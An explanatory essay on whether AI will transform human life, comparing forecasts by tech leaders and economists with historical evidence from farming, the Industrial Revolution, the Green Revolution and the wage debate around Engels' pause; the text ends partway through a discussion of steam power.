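# Will AI transform human life? The historical evidence, the forecasts and how to assess the claim

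## What does it mean to say that AI will transform human life?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do things that normally require human intelligence, such as translating a letter, diagnosing an illness or writing a program. Most of the systems behind the current debate are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Many of the people who build them say they will change human life as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. Some politicians agree, including Donald Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI "will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to The Journal's *We will slow down as much as necessary*. Many economists expect faster growth but no break with the past.

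### What people have actually said

Sam Altman heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with these and good governance people could in theory have anything else. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea of a "singularity" in a 2005 book, where he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Altman expects a gentler change, in which whole classes of jobs vanish while the world gets rich fast enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He also thinks that in the most important ways the 2030s may not be wildly different, since people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

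In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei guesses that such a system would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He expects that progress to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and possibly double the human lifespan. The essay describes a world in which everything goes right, and Amodei calls the whole exercise guesswork.

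Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, goes furthest, predicting that within 10 to 20 years work will be optional and money irrelevant (Rogelberg, 2026). His prediction about money depends on AI and robotics continuing to improve, which he thinks likely (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 he proposed that the US government send out cheques for a "Universal HIGH INCOME", arguing that these would not cause inflation because machines would produce goods faster than the government created money (International Business Times, 2026).

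By contrast, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. They still think AI matters a great deal. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and they describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today and a growing part of human work consists of controlling it. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They disagree with Altman more about speed, and about whether people stay in charge, than about how large the change will eventually be.

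### Four claims in one

Musk, Altman and to a lesser degree Amodei move quickly from what the machines will be able to do to how people will live. The route has four parts, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest:

1. AI becomes able to do most economically valuable work (the capability claim).
2. The use of AI raises output far above its past trend (the output claim).
3. The gains reach most people (the reach claim).
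4. People's lives go better as a result (the welfare claim).

By December 2026 there is considerable evidence for the capability claim. AI systems write software, run multi-step jobs on a computer with little supervision, and do original mathematics. Progress is clearest in mathematics. Three years ago OpenAI's models could manage only primary-school arithmetic, and in the late summer of 2026 one of them solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Altman told the UN Security Council in September (summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*). Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and AI now meets that part of it. Ability is still uneven across tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test framework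 covering ten areas of human cognition, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, with high marks for reading, writing and mathematics and low ones for long-term memory. Current models are stronger than GPT-5. Robots, on which much of Musk's forecast depends, are well behind the systems that work on a screen.

The phrase "most economically valuable work" also poses a problem because the work it covers changes over time, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value, and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. Machines already do most of what a farm labourer of 1800 did for a living, and nobody concludes that human labour has ended. A fair test of the capability claim therefore has to fix the list of tasks in advance.

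AI can become more capable without raising economic output much. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method from its development into products, and both from the slow process of reorganizing firms and offices around those products. They think each stage has its own speed limit, and that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI (which produces text or images), yet this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Usage has grown in the more than two years since, but many people can have a tool without working with it for many hours. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He expects the pace of cell growth, missing data, laws and habits to hold back even a very intelligent machine, but thinks greater intelligence will make it possible to get around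 many of these obstacles within years.

AI could also raise output without benefiting most people. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom O'Neill and colleagues quote, expects the rich to replace workers with AI, making a few people much richer and most people poorer. Musk's cheques are a concession to the same worry, since a government would hardly need to send everyone a high income if wages and falling prices were going to provide one. Altman wants superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) to be cheap and widely available once developers have learned to make it reliably pursue what people want. Amodei says he is less confident that AI can fix inequality and raise growth than that it can invent things. He thinks growth that enriched the developed world but did little for poor countries would be a moral failure.

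A country could double its income, share it out fairly and still become a worse place to live. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace in the way he expects it to favour health, and he worries that it makes propaganda and surveillance easier. O'Neill and colleagues cite a review which found that studies of AI's effect on wellbeing were split about evenly between positive and negative results. The positive results mostly concerned income, health and cognitive ability, and the negative ones inequality, social relationships and employment.

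The four claims also do not form a strict sequence in which each depends on the one before, because welfare can improve a great deal without an economic boom. If AI produced a cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's disease, for example, families would be enormously better off, but measured output might fall for a time as spending on care homes shrank.

### Transformative AI, for better or worse

Researchers often speak of "transformative AI". The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 described it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Transformative AI is therefore defined by its effect on the world, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability. O'Neill and colleagues describe AGI as a system that can learn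 and perform almost any intellectual task a human can. Narrower systems might be transformative if they were used widely enough, while an AGI that regulators kept in a laboratory would not be.

Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions gives a sense of scale, but his definition includes no measure or threshold. Two people could agree on every forecast for 2040 and still disagree about whether the result counts as transformative. Farming took thousands of years to spread across the world, while industry changed Britain over roughly a century, so "comparable" could refer to the size of the change, its speed or both. The definition is also hard to apply while events are under way, because much of what made the Industrial Revolution important came generations after the first steam engines.

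The claim that AI will transform human life is usable only if it specifies whose lives will change. A transformation is broad if the way most people live, work and die changes as much as it did with farming or industry, whether for better or worse. Abundance is a narrower and more optimistic idea, that most people will be able to afford far more of what they need and want than they can today. it-daily's *An Era of Abundance* reports that Musk uses the word for something stronger, a time when everyone can have anything they want. That version fails because some things people want, such as a particular house by a lake, exist only once.

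The phrase "whether for better or worse" matters because the word transformation sounds like praise. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Altman told the UN AI could turn out like a new renaissance or like "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray". At the same session, Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. Koopman (2026), in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, objected that Altman had his history backwards. He writes that around 1800 one English child in three died before the age of five, against about one in 200 today, and he credits the Industrial Revolution for the improvement. But Altman was talking about the upheaval and Koopman about its eventual results, and the same transformation can do harm and good at different times and for different people.

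Speed by itself can make good changes dangerous. The paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI will drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. To illustrate the danger, it imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, while people still think, argue and vote at their old speed. The Second World War then lasts about seven months, from its outbreak to the atom bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The paper forecasts longer healthy lives and a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy, but also new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy.

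### How to measure a transformation

Economists have standard measures for most of this, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | The value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, divided by its population | Who gets the income, unpaid work, and much of the benefit of things that are free |
| Labour productivity | Output per hour worked | Whether pay follows, and what becomes of people who have no work |
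| Total factor productivity (TFP) | The part of output growth that more labour or more capital does not explain | Its own cause: it is a remainder, and measurement errors end up in it |
| Real wage | Pay adjusted for the prices workers face | Everyone who does not earn a wage, and the hours and conditions behind the pay |
| Labour share | The part of national income, or of a sector's output, that goes to workers | The size of the total: workers can grow richer while their share falls |
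| Life expectancy | The years a newborn would live on average at current death rates | Health, freedom and contentment during those years |

GDP per person, labour productivity and total factor productivity are relevant to the output claim, while real wages and labour's share of income are relevant to the reach claim. No single number measures welfare well. Life expectancy captures only part of it and changes slowly.

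GDP attracts the most criticism. Altman has suggested that it might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", where AI makes things so cheap that the money value of output shrinks while people have more (Fortune, March 2026). Falling prices can reduce the money value of output, but statisticians adjust for them when they calculate real GDP. Goods that are free or entirely new are harder to account for. O'Neill and colleagues object to GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. They argue that economic activity is tightly bound to energy and material use, and that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met. Economists still dispute how far wellbeing levels off as income rises. If it does, AI could raise output as much as claimed and do little for the welfare of people who are already comfortable.

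### What different growth rates add up to

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from a little extra growth to "explosive growth", in which the whole economy grows about ten times faster than today, often put at 30 percent a year or more. Compounding makes the difference between these rates easier to picture. If income grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2 percent, roughly the long-run growth rate of income per person in rich countries, doubling takes 0.693 ÷ 0.0198, or 35 years. The last column starts from $75,000, Amodei's figure for American GDP per person.

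| Annual growth | Years to double | Multiple after 25 years | $75,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 | 1.6 | $123,000 |
| 4 percent | 17.7 | 2.7 | $200,000 |
| 15 percent | 5.0 | 33 | $2.5 million |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | 706 | $53 million |

Growth of 4 percent a year would be excellent for any rich country today. After 25 years, it would leave the average American about 60 percent better off than growth of 2 percent would, which is a large difference, but life would still be recognisable. At 15 percent, income per person would be 33 times higher after 25 years. At 30 percent, it would be about 700 times higher, a figure that means little because nobody knows what a person would buy with that much income, or whether today's prices would be any guide to it. When one forecaster says AI will "greatly" raise growth and another says it will not, it is worth first asking each for a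 number, because both may have 4 percent in mind.

The same arithmetic can be used to check bold forecasts. Amodei describes what he calls a dream scenario, in which GDP in the developing world grows by 20 percent a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present GDP per person in 5 to 10 years. He puts sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person at about $2,000, and China's is about $13,000. If the population stayed constant, growth of 20 percent a year would raise $2,000 to roughly $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, close to China's level only at the end of his range. But sub-Saharan Africa's population is growing by about 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, GDP per person would rise by about 17 percent a year and take nearly twelve years to reach China's present level. The best precedent Amodei offers is the growth of about 10 percent a year that several East Asian economies sustained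 in the late twentieth century.

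## Did earlier technological revolutions improve most people's lives in the end?

The inventions of the past 250 years have left most people richer and longer-lived than any of their ancestors. The switch from hunting and gathering to farming brought no such gain for thousands of years, and in many places it seems to have left people shorter and sicker. People who cite history as a reason for optimism about AI are usually thinking only of the recent cases. For example, the headline of Rikki Schlott's (2026) Cato Institute commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, claims that history "reminds us that tech makes lives better, not worse".

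| Change | What happened to ordinary people | How long most people waited | Who lost or missed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, from about 12,000 years ago | More people, often shorter, with no clear gain in child survival | Thousands of years | Early farmers in many regions |
| Industry, from about 1760 | Much higher incomes and, later, much longer lives | Over a century for the world as a whole | Enslaved and colonised people, and those harmed by pollution |
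| Inventions of 1870 to 1970 | Running water, electric light, cars, antibiotics | Decades in rich countries | Poor countries, which got them later or still lack some |
| Green Revolution in crops, from the 1960s | More food, higher incomes, fewer infant deaths | A few decades | Much of Africa, and farmers without irrigation |

### What farming did to people's bodies

Early farmers left no written records, so researchers study their bones. Adult height is a rough guide to childhood health because children who are often hungry or ill grow less. Wells, Pomeroy and Stock (2021), in *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, explain that farmers might have grown less than hunters because they ate a narrower range of foods, ran a greater risk of famine and caught more infections in their permanent settlements. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, cite a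 review that found declining height in 14 analyses across Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas.

Shorter skeletons could also mean that a shorter people had moved in. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility in 167 prehistoric Europeans by comparing each person's height, estimated from the long bones, with the height their genes predicted. Relative to the heights their genes predicted, early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. Adjusting for overall ancestry as well reduced the gap to 2.8 centimetres, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in eight if there were no real difference. The genetic scores explained only about 8 percent of the variation in height, and only 23 of the skeletons came from before farming. A modest decline in height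 in Europe is likely, but this study alone does not prove it.

Changes in height also varied by region. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,507 skeletons from seven regions and found that in most of them people were already getting shorter before they farmed. Height then stayed fairly stable in the Levant and China, where people domesticated local plants over thousands of years while still hunting and gathering. It fell in South Asia but rose in central and northern Europe, at around the time that the ability to digest milk as an adult was spreading. Small bodies may not be purely a sign of ill health. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* links smaller skeletons in the central Mediterranean with higher fertility, and suggests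 that early farmers' bodies put more energy into reproduction and less into growth.

Child survival is a simpler test, and it shows no clear improvement with farming. On average, 49 percent of children died across 17 hunter-gatherer societies, according to Our World in Data, a website that compiles long-run statistics. About half also died in historical farming societies, wherever researchers have looked. Holden Karnofsky, who coined the usual definition of transformative AI, guesses on his blog Cold Takes that quality of life fell noticeably with farming, which probably put more people under steep hierarchies and into slavery. He adds that he could easily change his mind.

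### Why more food did not mean richer farmers

Farmers can get far more food from a hectare than hunters can, so it is puzzling that they did not live much better. Thomas Malthus gave the classic explanation in 1798: population grows until it has used up the gain. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, turn this into a model in which the amount of land never changes and income per worker is

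y = (AX ÷ L)^α

Here A is the level of technology, X is land, L is the number of workers and α is a number between 0 and 1. The mechanism then runs as follows:

1. Someone finds a better way to grow food. A rises, and each worker produces more.
2. Parents spend a fixed share of their income, γ, on children. If a child costs ρ to raise, each adult has γy ÷ ρ surviving children, so higher income means larger families.
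3. The next generation is bigger but has the same land. Each additional worker adds less food than the one before, and income per worker falls.
4. Population stops growing when each adult has exactly one surviving child (children in the model have a single parent). That happens when y = ρ ÷ γ.

The last formula does not include technology, so income returns to a level that depends only on what children cost and how much parents spend on them, while the number of people per hectare ends up proportional to A. If α is one half and A doubles, income per worker first rises by 41 percent. One generation later it is 19 percent above the old level, then 9 percent, then 4 percent, while the population climbs towards twice its former size.

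Ashraf and Galor tested the theory's prediction that better technology would lead to denser populations rather than higher incomes. Regions with many wild plants and animals suitable for domestication took up farming earlier, which gave them a long head start in technology. In the years 1, 1000 and 1500, these regions had denser populations but no detectably higher income per person. The income finding is weaker than the population finding because income figures for such early dates are rough reconstructions.

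The trap was also weaker than in the model. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that English productivity started growing around 1600, at 2 percent per decade until 1800 and about 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. They find that even before the Industrial Revolution, population growth lowered wages too little to prevent lasting gains. Britain left the trap because production grew faster than population for long enough, and later because parents chose to have fewer children. Its population rose from 5 million in 1700 to over 30 million by the end of the nineteenth century, according to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, and income per person rose too.

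### Two centuries of industry

| World average | Around 1800 or earlier | Recent | When most of the change came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (1990 dollars) | 90 to 200 | 6,539 (2000) | After 1900 |
| Life expectancy at birth | About 30 years | 73 years (2023) | After 1900 |
| Children who die before age five | More than 4 in 10 | About 4 in 100 | After 1900 |
| People in extreme poverty | About three-quarters (1820) | Roughly one in eight (2014) | After 1955 |

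The gains took generations to reach most people. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* puts the world average at 32 years in 1900, about 140 years after industrialisation began in Britain. Even in Britain, wages lagged behind output for decades. Since 1900, life expectancy has more than doubled in every region of the world, and adults as well as children live longer.

The income figures come from the economist Brad DeLong, and the rise they show will probably look too steep to anyone used to ordinary GDP statistics. DeLong multiplied growth since 1800 by about four to account for goods, such as antibiotics, that nobody could buy then. Ashraf and Galor estimate that income rose about tenfold over two centuries, which is close to DeLong's figure without that adjustment.

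The poverty row is the most disputed. In *Global extreme poverty*, the economic historian Michail Moatsos counted people as extremely poor if they could not afford a basket of basic necessities at local prices. By this measure, more than half the world was extremely poor until about 1955. The share had halved by 2001 and halved again by 2014. Using a basket that includes a healthy diet, Moatsos (2022) found that 31 percent of the world, or 2.4 billion people, were poor in 2018. That share had fallen by a factor of 2.4 over the period he studied, but the number of poor people had more than tripled because the population grew so much.

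Jason Hickel, in *Extreme poverty isn't natural, it's created*, objects to an older, widely shared chart that put about 40 percent of Americans in extreme poverty in 1820. The historian Robert Allen, working from what people consumed, found a figure close to zero. World Bank figures, which use a line of $3 a day, show extreme poverty falling from 47 percent of the world in 1981 to about 10 percent today, but Currency News' *Has extreme poverty really plunged since the 1980s?* (2025) objects that a line in dollars ignores what basic needs cost in a particular place. These disputes affect estimates of how much poverty fell and when, but not the evidence that survival improved, because deaths are much easier to count than real incomes.

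Luke Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which grew out of his work for Open Philanthropy, makes the broadest comparison. It charts six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, GDP per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, the share of people living in democracies, and war-making capacity, which he used as a proxy for overall technological power. All six are nearly flat for 2,800 years, then turn sharply upward shortly after 1800. Life expectancy may have changed by about five years over the pre-industrial period, but it has risen by about 36 years since. Neither the fall of Rome nor the Black Death, which he estimates killed nearly 10 percent of humanity, had a lasting effect on any of the measures.

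Some of that flatness is assumed. No yearly data exist for life expectancy and poverty before about 1800, so Muehlhauser drew a gently rising line to represent what historians believe. The figures for energy and war cover only the leading societies of East and West. He gave up on measuring slavery. He also found no long-run data on happiness or people's relationships, so the chart cannot show whether people became happier. Counting better weapons as a gain in wellbeing is odd too, though he argues that a society able to fly bombs across the world can also fly passengers. These gaps and flaws could not plausibly hide a second change as large as the one after 1800, at least in health and income.

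### The inventions of 1870 to 1970

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the biggest changes in daily life came after the age of steam, during what he calls a special century for the United States, from 1870 to 1970. Americans in 1870 lit their homes with lamps and candles, and carried water in and waste out by hand. Gordon cites a calculation that a North Carolina housewife of the 1880s walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. By 1970 almost every American home had electricity, running water and an indoor toilet, most families owned a car, and doctors could cure infections that used to kill. American life expectancy rose from about 47 years in 1900 to 71 in 1970, but only to 79 by 2019.

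Gordon says many of these changes could happen only once. A house gets running water once, and travel sped up from the horse to the jet airliner and then stopped getting faster. Computers transformed a smaller part of life, mainly communication, entertainment and the handling of information. His productivity figures are consistent with this. American total factor productivity grew by 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.57 percent from 1970 to 1994. Growth rose to 1.03 percent from 1994 to 2004, when businesses adopted the internet, then fell to 0.40 percent from 2004 to 2014.

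In an earlier paper Gordon asked readers to choose between giving up everything invented since 2002 and giving up running water and indoor toilets. Few people would give up the plumbing, but the choice is unfair because it compares one decade of electronics with plumbing as a whole. A fairer choice would take away every computer, including those that run the water system. Another objection is that GDP misses much of the value of free services such as online search. Gordon replies that it missed even more in his special century, when no statistic recorded the value of preventing a child's death from typhoid. I can't find a good answer to that reply for the period up to 2014, but it doesn't settle the question for later inventions.

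The new industries also changed what people did for a living. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) says technology created new tasks for people such as engineers and telephone operators, and that this raised wages from the second half of the nineteenth century onwards.

### The Green Revolution

In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation began funding crop research in Mexico, where the plant breeder Norman Borlaug developed short, sturdy wheat that could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over. Breeders in the Philippines released a similar rice in 1966. With enough water and fertiliser, the new varieties produced far more grain per hectare than traditional ones. Muehlhauser notes that some credit this work with saving over a billion people from starvation. Nobody can really know that number, because it depends on what farmers and governments would have done without the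 seeds.

Comparisons between places that gained early and places that gained late give firmer answers. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that the new crop varieties raised yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010, and that GDP per person in the developing world would have been 17 percent lower in 2010 if the Green Revolution had come ten years later. Using records of 600,000 births, Jan von der Goltz and colleagues (2020) found that the spread of modern varieties cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from a starting level of 18 percent.

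Gollin and his co-authors find that higher yields slowed population growth. They estimate that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have added over 200 million people to the developing world. Malthus would have expected the extra food to increase the population, but his mechanism depends on higher incomes leading to larger families, and they no longer did.

The benefits were uneven. The first varieties suited irrigated wheat and rice farming in Asia. Much of sub-Saharan Africa gained little for decades because people there grow other crops on rain-fed land. In the Indian state of Punjab, farmers have pumped groundwater faster than rain replaces it.

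### How much do inventors keep?

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations to society between 1948 and 2001. If inventors and their investors had kept most of the value of earlier technologies, average income could have risen while most people stayed poor.

Nordhaus treated an innovation as something that lowers the cost of making a product. An innovator can keep the price above the new, lower cost for a while and pocket the difference as extra profit. Then competitors copy the idea or patents run out, the price falls, and the saving passes to buyers. Using data on productivity and profits in American business outside farming, Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 7 percent of the saving at first, and that this share shrank by about 20 percent a year. The saving itself lasts. If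 r is the rate at which one discounts future gains, the innovator's share of the total is

0.07 × r ÷ (r + 0.20)

With r at 9 percent, that comes to 2.2 percent.

Nordhaus did not show that everyone benefits from innovation, though people often quote this number as proof. The other 98 percent goes to buyers, including rich people and other companies, and people with little money buy little. The calculation does not subtract the losses of workers whose skills became worthless or of people who breathed the smoke. It is also an average over half a century in which competition usually eroded profits, and a firm without competitors could keep far more.

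### People whom the averages hide

For millions of people, industrial technology made life worse. The cotton gin of 1793, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, made cotton profitable across the American South as demand from British mills was growing. American slaveholders held about 700,000 people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860, many of whom grew the cotton that the mills spun. Their forced labour was part of the Industrial Revolution, but their descendants waited generations for a share of its benefits.

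Steamships, railways and modern rifles also helped European states conquer most of Africa and much of Asia. Colonial governments built railways and some hospitals, but they ran their colonies largely for the benefit of the ruling country. In British India, millions died in famines in the late nineteenth century while merchants continued to export grain.

The World Health Organization attributes about 4.2 million early deaths in 2019 to outdoor air pollution, much of it from burning fuel. Carbon dioxide does most of its damage later, and often to people in poor countries who burned very little coal or oil. Today's life expectancy figures don't include that future damage, so the Industrial Revolution's overall effect on people's lives is not yet known.

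### Did technology do it?

Technology advanced and lives improved, but many other things changed over the same period. According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, 88 percent of people could not read in 1800, compared with 13 percent today, and slavery was common in most of the world but is now illegal everywhere. Because these changes happened together, a chart cannot show which caused which. Muehlhauser calls the assumption that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of the upward trends he charts "quite plausibly wrong". He also points out that Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in the ancient world and no industrial revolution followed.

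Public health is the best-supported explanation for much of the rise in life expectancy. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries in the 1930s and the 1960s and found that, at the same level of income, people lived much longer in the later decade. He attributed only 10 to 25 percent of the world's gain in life expectancy between those decades to rising incomes. Most of the rest came from measures that even poor countries could adopt, such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides against malaria. This is evidence against economic growth as the main cause of longer lives in that period, but hardly against technology, since vaccines and antibiotics are technologies.

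Narrower questions are also hard to settle. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that filtering and chlorinating water caused nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees revisited the question in 2022 using 25 cities, and found that neither clean water nor the other public health measures they studied had contributed substantially to the fall. Since researchers with good city records disagree this much about clean water, no precise figure for technology's share of two centuries of progress is trustworthy.

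Schooling also matters, partly because it helps people use what others have invented. Emmanuela Gakidou and colleagues (2010) attributed about half of the reduction in child deaths between 1970 and 2009 to better education among women. But educated women also tend to be richer and live nearer a clinic, so the true effect of education may be smaller.

Trade and politics often determined whether people could use existing inventions. Poverty in China, as the World Bank measures it, fell steeply following reforms after 1978 that let farmers sell their own crops and opened the country to foreign trade. Fertiliser and container ships already existed before the reforms. Twenty years earlier, China had suffered a famine during the Great Leap Forward, a government campaign to industrialise rapidly. Our World in Data lists the fall in life expectancy during that famine among the largest since the Second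 World War.

The effects of medicine, schools and governments can't be split into separate percentages and added up, because each depends on the others. Preventing measles, for example, takes both a vaccine and a nurse to give it. The history supports the claim that new technology made the gains of the past two centuries possible, since no society had today's child survival or incomes without it. Institutions strongly influenced who received those gains and how soon. North and South Korea could draw on the same world stock of inventions when their war ended in 1953, but South Korea is now rich, while North Korea had a famine in the 1990s.

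## How long did the gains of the Industrial Revolution take to reach workers, and who lost?

On most estimates, British workers' living standards did not rise markedly until the 1830s or 1840s, about two generations after the first cotton mills. Economic historians still disagree about how far pay fell behind output in the meantime and whether factory owners took the difference. Hundreds of thousands of hand spinners and weavers did much worse than average, and their trades never recovered.

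British output per worker is said to have risen much faster than real wages during a period usually dated about 1790 to 1840. The economic historian Robert Allen called this period "Engels' pause", after the German writer Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described the mills and slums of northern England and accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) put the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at 46 percent and the rise in real wages at 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. The worst stretch for workers was 1800 to 1830, when real wages did not grow while output per worker grew by 0.63 percent a year.

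### Allen's explanation: too little capital

Allen starts from a shortage of capital, which here means machines and mills as well as the houses and streets that a growing industrial town needs. Inventions such as mechanical spinning made each worker more productive, which in Allen's model has the same effect as adding workers without adding buildings or machines for them to use. Capital becomes scarce, so its owners can charge more for it.

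How much more the owners of capital can charge when it is scarce depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Allen estimated it at about 0.2 for capital and labour in 1810, which is very low. At that value, if capital per unit of effective labour (the number of workers multiplied by how productive technology makes them) falls by 1 percent, the return on capital rises by about 5 percent relative to the pay for a unit of effective labour. Owners then receive a larger share of national income. On Allen's figures, the profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the mid-nineteenth, while labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent to about half.

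The gap closed because profits paid for new capital. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so all saving in the model comes from the owners of businesses and land:

investment ÷ national income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share

In Allen's figures, profits grew from 26 percent of national income in 1800 to 38.5 percent in 1840, while the share going to rent shrank. With these figures, the formula gives a rise in investment from 7.6 to 9.3 percent of national income. By the middle of the century Britain had enough capital to match its technology, and after that wages rose about as fast as output per worker.

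Allen concludes that wages could not have kept pace earlier, because owners with smaller profits would have invested less. This assumes that workers would still have saved nothing if they had earned more, which nobody can test. Allen set the model's numbers using only the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the wage stall and recovery in between. That match is much weaker evidence for the model if labour's share of income did not really fall.

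### What workers buy and what workers make

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) argues that workers' share of national income did not fall. Allen had calculated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent. Nicholas Crafts, who had helped produce the output estimates Allen used, repeated the calculation and found that output per worker rose by 39 percent. Newer data gave 38.4 percent. Allen's wage figure came from a series by the economic historian Charles Feinstein. Adjusting the same wages with the price index Allen preferred gives a rise of 18 percent.

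These corrections narrow the gap but don't close it. Crafts's larger point is about which prices to use when adjusting wages for inflation, and a made-up example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a mill hand earns 60 shillings a week making 100 yards of cloth, which sell for a shilling (12 pence) a yard. Leaving aside the cost of raw cotton, the worker gets 60 percent of the cloth's value and the owner gets 40 percent. Better machines then raise output to 150 yards, and competition pushes the price down to 8 pence a yard. The week's cloth still sells for 100 shillings, and the mill hand still earns 60.

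Output per worker has risen by half, but if the mill hand spends everything on bread and rent, and those prices have not changed, real pay has not risen. Measured in cloth, the wage has also risen by half, from 60 yards to 90. The owner still gets 40 shillings, so the gain has gone to whoever buys the cloth.

In early nineteenth-century Britain, many of those buyers lived abroad. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44 percent between 1801 and 1840, largely because cotton goods became much cheaper. Crafts therefore calculated wages both ways.

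| 1770 = 100 | Output per worker | Wages, adjusted for consumer prices | Wages, adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 |

Wages lagged behind output when adjusted for consumer prices, the right measure for judging how workers lived. The lag was clearest in the 1830s and 1840s. But wages nearly kept up when adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced, which is the right way to judge how employers and workers divided the proceeds. Crafts puts labour's share of national income at 55.8 percent in 1800, 59.2 percent in 1840 and 60.2 percent in 1860. Profits grew from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but this gain came from landowners, whose rents fell from 22 percent to 8.5 percent.

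Crafts took his starting share for 1800 from Allen's data and calculated profits as what was left after wages and rents, so errors in either affect the profit figure. But Allen's later work supports Crafts's result. Crafts reports that Allen used contemporaries' tables of social classes and their incomes to put labour's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. This is a serious problem for the 2009 model. With Crafts's shares for 1840, Allen's savings formula gives investment of 7.3 percent of national income, slightly less than in 1800, whereas actual investment had risen to about 11 percent. Something other than a shift of income from workers to owners must have paid for much of the new capital.

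### Steam took a century

Crafts argues that wages rose so little because there were few gains for owners and workers to share. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of British workers, and most people still worked in trades that the famous inventions had barely changed.

Steam power is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy that keeps improving and prompts further inventions. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Crafts estimates how much steam added to the yearly growth of labour productivity:

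| Period | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760 to 1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800 to 1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830 to 1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850 to 1870 | 0.41 |
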